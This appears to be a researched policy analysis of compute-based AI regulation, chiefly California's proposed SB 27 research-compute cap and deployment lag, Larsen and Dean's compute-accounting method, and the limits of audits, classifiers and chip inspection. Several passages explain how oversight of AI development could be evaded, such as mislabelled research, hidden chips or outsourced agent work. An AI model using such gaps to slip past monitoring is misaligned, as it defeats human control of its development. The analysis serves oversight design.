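A separate line for evaluation would be one entry in a fuller account of how a developer uses its chips. On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would require the largest AI developers to publish such an account every month. The account would cover research and serving customers as well as training, but the total would not determine whether a model counts as dangerous. The bill would also limit the share of compute these developers use for research. Some other designs cover repeated runs without requiring a running total.

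### Triggers that need no running total

Ord's two-level threshold has a lower figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of heavy inference. The small model with a billion users took 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the rule wouldn't cover it, however many users it gained. The example model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so if its developer had trained it to reason at length, the rule would cover it before any customer or agent used it. A regulator would still need to identify which models benefit from heavy inference. It could test each model at a small and a large token budget and compare the scores, but then the developer wouldn't know for certain which threshold applied until after training.

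Caparelli Piochi's declared maximum budget for one call does not change the threshold. A maximum of 64,000 tokens on the example model would be about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP. The regulator would learn how much compute one call can use, but not how many calls anyone makes.

A trigger based on hardware capacity covers every use, because an operator knows what its machines can do regardless of which jobs they run. President Biden's revoked order used such a trigger. A cluster had to exceed 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100 chips at their low-precision rating. It also had to have networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

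That threshold is high for inference. With chips running at 10% of their rated speed, serving a trillion tokens a day on the example model needs about 23% of the threshold capacity, and the secret project with 10,000 agents needs about 1%. The operator of a larger site would have to report the site, but the report wouldn't reveal the project. The networking condition also suits training better than inference, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, while copies of a model answering separate questions hardly need to.

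California came close to adopting a related rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to follow written procedures whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Because the test was an amount of compute, a customer running an enormous number of agents might also have met it. According to a California Assembly analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened the working group whose report shaped SB 53.

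Legislators can also identify developers by size. SB 53's revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), so a company knows in January whether it meets that part of the definition. The threshold is $500 million, but a July 2025 version of the bill set it at $100 million. According to the California Assembly analysis of that version, the threshold was meant to spare smaller startups.

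Spending tests work similarly. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. New York's law originally had a $100 million floor for compute costs, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments removed it.

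The table applies these triggers to two of the earlier cases.

| Trigger | Small model with a billion users | Secret project with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Outside, at 4.5 × 10^23 | Covered through the model, if it was trained to reason |
| Declared budget per call | Shows the largest call, not the number of calls | Shows nothing about internal use |
| Cluster above 10^20 operations per second | About 12% of the limit | About 1% of the limit |
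| Revenue or spending | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

Revenue and spending are poor evidence of what a model can do, and a lean laboratory with a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds for both. But a size test applies to the whole company, so the resulting duty can cover internal work that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. SB 27 uses a size test for this purpose.

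### What SB 27 would require

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed early account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors. The bill's two main limits would take effect on 1 April 2027 and apply only to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

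At the chip prices used earlier, $1 billion buys about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company in scope would normally be far above the training threshold as well. Epoch AI's spending estimates for four companies put OpenAI and Anthropic well above $1 billion and MiniMax and Z.ai far below it. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

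The first limit caps the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier AI research and development. According to Lifland and colleagues, it covers ordinary training and experiments as well as AI agents doing research, though Focal News describes it as a cap on AI that improves itself. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

Under a percentage cap, the amount of research a company can do grows with its total compute. With a 20% cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for research, or 400,000 if it grew to two million. A company with many customers could also do more research than a rival with few, because its total compute is larger.

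The second limit is a waiting period, which Lifland and colleagues call a deployment lag. It applies to frontier models, defined here as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For some time after last changing such a model's parameters, the developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to make material improvements to frontier architectures or training processes. The developer may still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security.

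The bill also leaves the length of the lag blank. If it were 90 days, a developer that finished training a model on 1 May could start using it to do research on 30 July. If the developer fine-tuned the model on 1 July, the 90 days would restart and the date would move to 29 September.

The lag deals with a case that a compute total handles badly. In the earlier example, agents used 10^23 FLOP to find a technique that halved the cost of the next model. That is a tiny share of a large company's compute, so the work would barely count toward a cap. The lag would prohibit the work until the waiting period ended, however much compute it used.

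Evaluation is permitted during the lag, so developers could test a new model without waiting. How tests are classified under the cap matters more. If they counted as research, they would compete with capabilities work for the capped compute, as discussed earlier. If they counted as risk mitigation, they could help a developer meet another requirement the state might impose.

California's Office of Emergency Services could require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to risk mitigation. Lifland and colleagues say the office would gain this power in July 2027, along with other powers to limit the rate of AI progress. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the lag every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome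 options before acting.

The monthly reports would show how each developer divides its compute among risk mitigation, research and customer service, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Lifland and colleagues add that developers would report what their frontier models can do and survey employees on topics including how much AI speeds up their work. A regulator could compare the survey answers with the compute figures. If staff reported that agents had doubled their output while the share of compute for research stayed flat, a regulator looking only at that share would have missed the change.

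SB 27 is still a proposal. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), less than three months before the limits are due to start. A companion bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's training threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). So even legislators who want developers to account for all their compute would keep training compute as the test for a frontier model.

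### Weaknesses that supporters see

Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", provide about a year for safety research and for negotiating a more lasting slowdown. Their first worry is that neither the cap nor the lag covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model just below that threshold could outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A developer could then keep automating its research without breaking either rule.

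The example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, is just small enough to be exempt, so its developer could assign 10,000 agents to AI research on the day training ended. The exemption might also cover a lot of ordinary research, such as small-scale trials of new ideas. If trials on small models fell outside the cap even when they supported work on a larger model, the reported share could look low at a company that did little besides research.

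The same 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies are in scope, because only research spending on models above it counts toward the $1 billion. Lifland and colleagues worry that some companies could easily stay below that figure, so they recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would bring in many harmless small experiments, but only at companies that already spend enormous sums. A percentage cap also means little unless all research is counted.

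They also doubt the bill would take effect soon enough. For one forecaster in the group, the median date for AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the limits would start. The others expect it later that year.

Newsweek and White both describe the monthly reports as subject to independent verification, but Lifland and colleagues point out that verification becomes compulsory only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and that the regulator could not audit the reports itself before then. Until then, developers would be reporting their own compliance with a rule that reduces their research capacity.

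Research could also move outside the developer. A startup could use a large developer's model to do AI research without being subject to the lag or adding to the developer's capped share, and the developer might later get the results. A company-wide total can't show whether this is happening, because it counts the startup's runs as ordinary customer use.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue if that is greater. Only the attorney general could seek them. If the percentage were very low, the fines might not deter anyone. A single violation lasting a whole quarter would cost about $92 million at the fixed rate, less than 1% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

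Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 because of the urgency, but says that a year ago the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been too great. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional compute caps.

### Larsen and Dean's accounting method

A cap on research needs a way to sort every job a company runs. Larsen and Dean published a method three weeks before the bill appeared. To see how it works, suppose an internal agent spends ten hours on 400 chips looking for a way to shorten training.

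The company logs the 4,000 GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, the model and the number of tokens. The entry also identifies the account that started the job and links to any research jobs the agent launched. Each R&D job's entry links back to the agent that started it and includes the job's code and datasets. An auditor can follow these links to find research that began with an innocent-looking request. Customer jobs and monitoring jobs have their own types of entry.

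Companies use several kinds of chip, so the method converts all GPU-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If each of the 400 chips counts as 2.5 H100s, the job's total is 10,000 H100-hours.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide whether the job helped improve capabilities. It counts if it helped at all, even as part of a safety project, and the agent's search for shorter training clearly counts. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

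Classification has to be largely automatic. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and reviewing them by hand at one a minute, without stopping, would take a person about 1,900 years.

**Disclosure.** The company publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip-conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, weighted toward larger projects. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting.

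**Audit.** A third party checks the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that has not slowed its research.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs that later feed training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% overlap between customer runs and training data is a share of the company's total compute, which makes it five times the 0.4% given earlier. Larsen and Dean add this overlap to the 64%, bringing capabilities work to 66%. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

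The split has no separate line for evaluation, but adding one would be easy, since the company has to log the jobs anyway.

Readers can use the random sample to check how a company classifies its compute. If 10% of the compute that a company labels non-capabilities is really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is mislabelled is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26%. The check also depends on the reader recognising a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

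Larsen and Dean project that an auditor could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. That projection depends on measures beyond the five steps, and they argue that the steps alone are not robust enough to verify a slowdown. No one has measured that error rate in an audit.

An error of that size might be tolerable for a cap. If it means six percentage points, a reported share of 20% could be 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the same error would be much too large for finding a single project. By the earlier estimate, 6% of OpenAI's daily compute is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the secret project uses in 100 days. An auditor would have to find such a project in the log entries, because the totals would look the same with or without it.

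Larsen and Dean consider two problems especially worrying because they can arise without a deliberate lie. Staff may use outside compute that the company doesn't log, or describe capabilities work as something else because the cap gives them a reason to. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies explicitly deny both practices in each disclosure. They expect boards and chief executives to check their companies more carefully if they risk making a false statement, although executives could still lie and employees could still hide work from them.

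### How the unit changes the result

According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Larsen and Dean count GPU-hours. The two measures can give very different figures for research's share of compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical GPUs and uses 20,000 to train research models at 40% of their rated speed and 80,000 to serve customers at 10%. Research accounts for 20% of the GPU-hours but half of the operations.

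Under a 20% cap, this company would comply by one measure and far exceed the limit by the other. If the 20,000 chips ran research agents at 10% of rated speed, research would make up 20% by both measures. Counting operations therefore gives training more weight than agent work on the same number of chips. That seems backwards for a bill whose sponsors present it as a response to AI automating its own development.

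Chip-hours are also easier to check, since a company knows how many chips it has and how long they ran. But different kinds of chips are hard to compare. Suppose a company uses 40,000 H100s for research and 40,000 newer chips to serve customers. If it counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes 29% of its compute. It could just as honestly use a ratio of 3.5, perhaps because the newer chips have more memory and serve customers faster, and research's share would then be 22%.

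Lifland and colleagues object that developers could choose whichever method and assignment of chips gives the lowest research share, and that companies with a wider mix of chips would have more options to choose from. Publishing the ratios, as Larsen and Dean propose, would let outsiders redo the calculation. Better still, the regulator could set one table of ratios for every company, which would remove most of the choice. It would have to update the table as new chips came out.

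The European Commission's 30% margin for estimates suits a threshold for models that differ by factors of ten, but it is loose for a cap. If a company reports a research share of 20% and its research compute is 30% higher than it estimated, the true share is about 25%.

Some errors cancel out, though, when a developer reports the share of its compute that goes to research. A company that overestimates the speed of all its chips by 30% still reports the right share, because its figures for research compute and total compute are both 30% too high. A developer can therefore report how it divides its compute more accurately than its total in FLOP, provided it treats every chip and job the same way.

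### What outsiders can check

Regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Monthly reports on every use of compute would give California far more to check, and Ziosi and colleagues already argue that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

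Cloud records are the best place to start checking a developer's reported total. Providers already keep data on chip-hours, chip types, networking and power for billing and fraud detection, and the hardware paper rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they miss machines that a developer owns. But splitting work among cloud companies is less of a problem when a law requires a developer to report everything than when it limits each task, because an auditor can ask for every provider's invoices and compare them with the log.

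An auditor could do a similar check using company accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 would buy about 4.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run roughly a million chips for six months. If a company with that expense logged only 3 billion hours, the auditor would ask it to explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the expense includes more than chips and prices vary, but it would expose a large omission.

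Identifying what a job was for is harder. The hardware paper cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But when training jobs are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be false positives. If 1% of a million jobs are AI training and the classifier is 95% accurate on both training and other jobs, it flags 9,500 training jobs and 49,500 others. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on disguised workloads.

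The classifier also doesn't identify what repeated runs are for. An agent doing AI research and an agent fixing a customer's website may run the same model on the same chips, so their power and network signals will look much alike. An auditor needs to know the account and the purpose, and sometimes needs to read the transcript.

Chips could count their own operations. H100s already have counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. The hardware paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. By that estimate, even if work had started when Becker introduced the bill, the controls would not be widespread until mid-2032 at the earliest, more than five years after the cap is due to begin.

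A developer might also leave some chips out of its log. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors could find undeclared chips under an international agreement. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and has located the facilities that house 15%. Its search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one could find more.

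Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 10% of their low-precision rating, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they could complete the secret project's 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in about five days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as inspectors have to look for smaller amounts of compute. A California developer with audited accounts has fewer places to hide chips than a government does, but inspectors can't rely on satellites to find one modest project.

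Ansari's September 2026 review is the broadest assessment of ways to govern models in use. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale of readiness, using evidence from four commercial providers. Fifteen of them build on commercial systems already in production. A second rater scored seven of the 20, giving the same rating on five and a rating one step more cautious on the other two.

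The count of 15 can include mechanisms that no regulator could rely on yet, because a mechanism gets the top rating if a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Call meters, for example, work well for billing but were not built to catch a provider that misreports its own use. Ansari finds that these mechanisms are ready only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a powerful state.

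SB 27 falls between those cases. The companies it covers have auditors, employees and investors who might notice a false report, but each company has a strong commercial reason to underreport its research. California would need more than tools that work only with willing companies, but much less than an international treaty would require.

### Customers' privacy

Calculating a developer's total compute requires little personal information. An auditor can work out how much goes to customers from token counts and chip-hours, without reading what anyone wrote. Larsen and Dean's log does include transcripts of customer conversations, unless the customer has an agreement that the provider will not retain them. For a hospital with such an agreement, the log would show only an account, a model and a number of tokens.

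An auditor could mostly read transcripts from the developer's own agents and only occasionally read customers' transcripts. The agents' transcripts would provide most of the evidence needed for a rule about internal use. Employees have some privacy interests too, but a company can reasonably keep records of the research it pays for.

A developer's reported total compute would leave out research that it outsources to customers. To tell whether a startup is using a model for AI research or for an accounting product, someone might have to read its prompts, which could contain trade secrets. Ansari notes that the law on this kind of monitoring lags behind the technology. A narrower rule could require developers to disclose contracts under which they receive research results from outside companies. That would miss informal exchanges, but nobody would have to inspect the queries of millions of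 unrelated customers.

If the reports are published, competitors could learn something from changes in the research share every two weeks and from the sampled descriptions of 30 projects, even though these descriptions cover only non-capabilities work. California could publish the percentages and give the descriptions only to the auditor and the regulator. The public would then have to trust the auditor's and regulator's judgement about how projects are classified.

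### Cost and competition

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusive definitions a "compliance tax" and objects to imposing audits and reporting duties on developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. It was criticizing training thresholds in August 2026, before SB 27 existed, and its objection applies less well to that bill, which has a $1 billion spending test. Becker has no figure yet for the cost of independent evaluation. If it cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of the research spending of the smallest company the bill covers, but half the budget of a startup that spends $20 million, which is a good reason not to cover such a startup.

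The Center also makes the opposite complaint, that definitions based on training compute leave out risky models, and this is a stronger objection to SB 27. A capable small model distilled from a large one could fall under the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP and avoid both limits. The Center prefers a definition based on capabilities, which could better identify which models to cover, but a regulator would still need compute figures to enforce a cap on research.

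Another objection is that large companies favour rules that burden their rivals. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November proposals for frontier legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Those proposals also included a waiting period, and Sacks was not talking about SB 27. Mowshowitz expects critics to make the same charge against the California bills. He replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

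This reply is convincing about small rivals, because a company below $1 billion could do as much research as it liked, but it doesn't settle what would happen among the companies in scope. A percentage cap favours those with large customer businesses. If Google already used a larger share of its compute for customers than Anthropic, the same cap would force Anthropic to make deeper cuts. Limiting the absolute amount of research compute would avoid that bias, but it would fall hardest on the company with the most chips.

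The Reason Foundation warns that rules will become harder to follow if five or ten more states write their own. Its example is partly out of date, since New York has adopted California's wording, but monthly accounts would give states more ways to diverge. One state could ask for GPU-hours and another for operations, with different rules for evaluations and idle chips, and a developer would have to sort the same jobs again for each. A common log like Larsen and Dean's would reduce this work, because a developer could produce several summaries from one set of records.

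Congress may take the decision away from the states. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years after enactment any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft, but that its current text could conflict with some of California's proposals for testing and controlling AI development.
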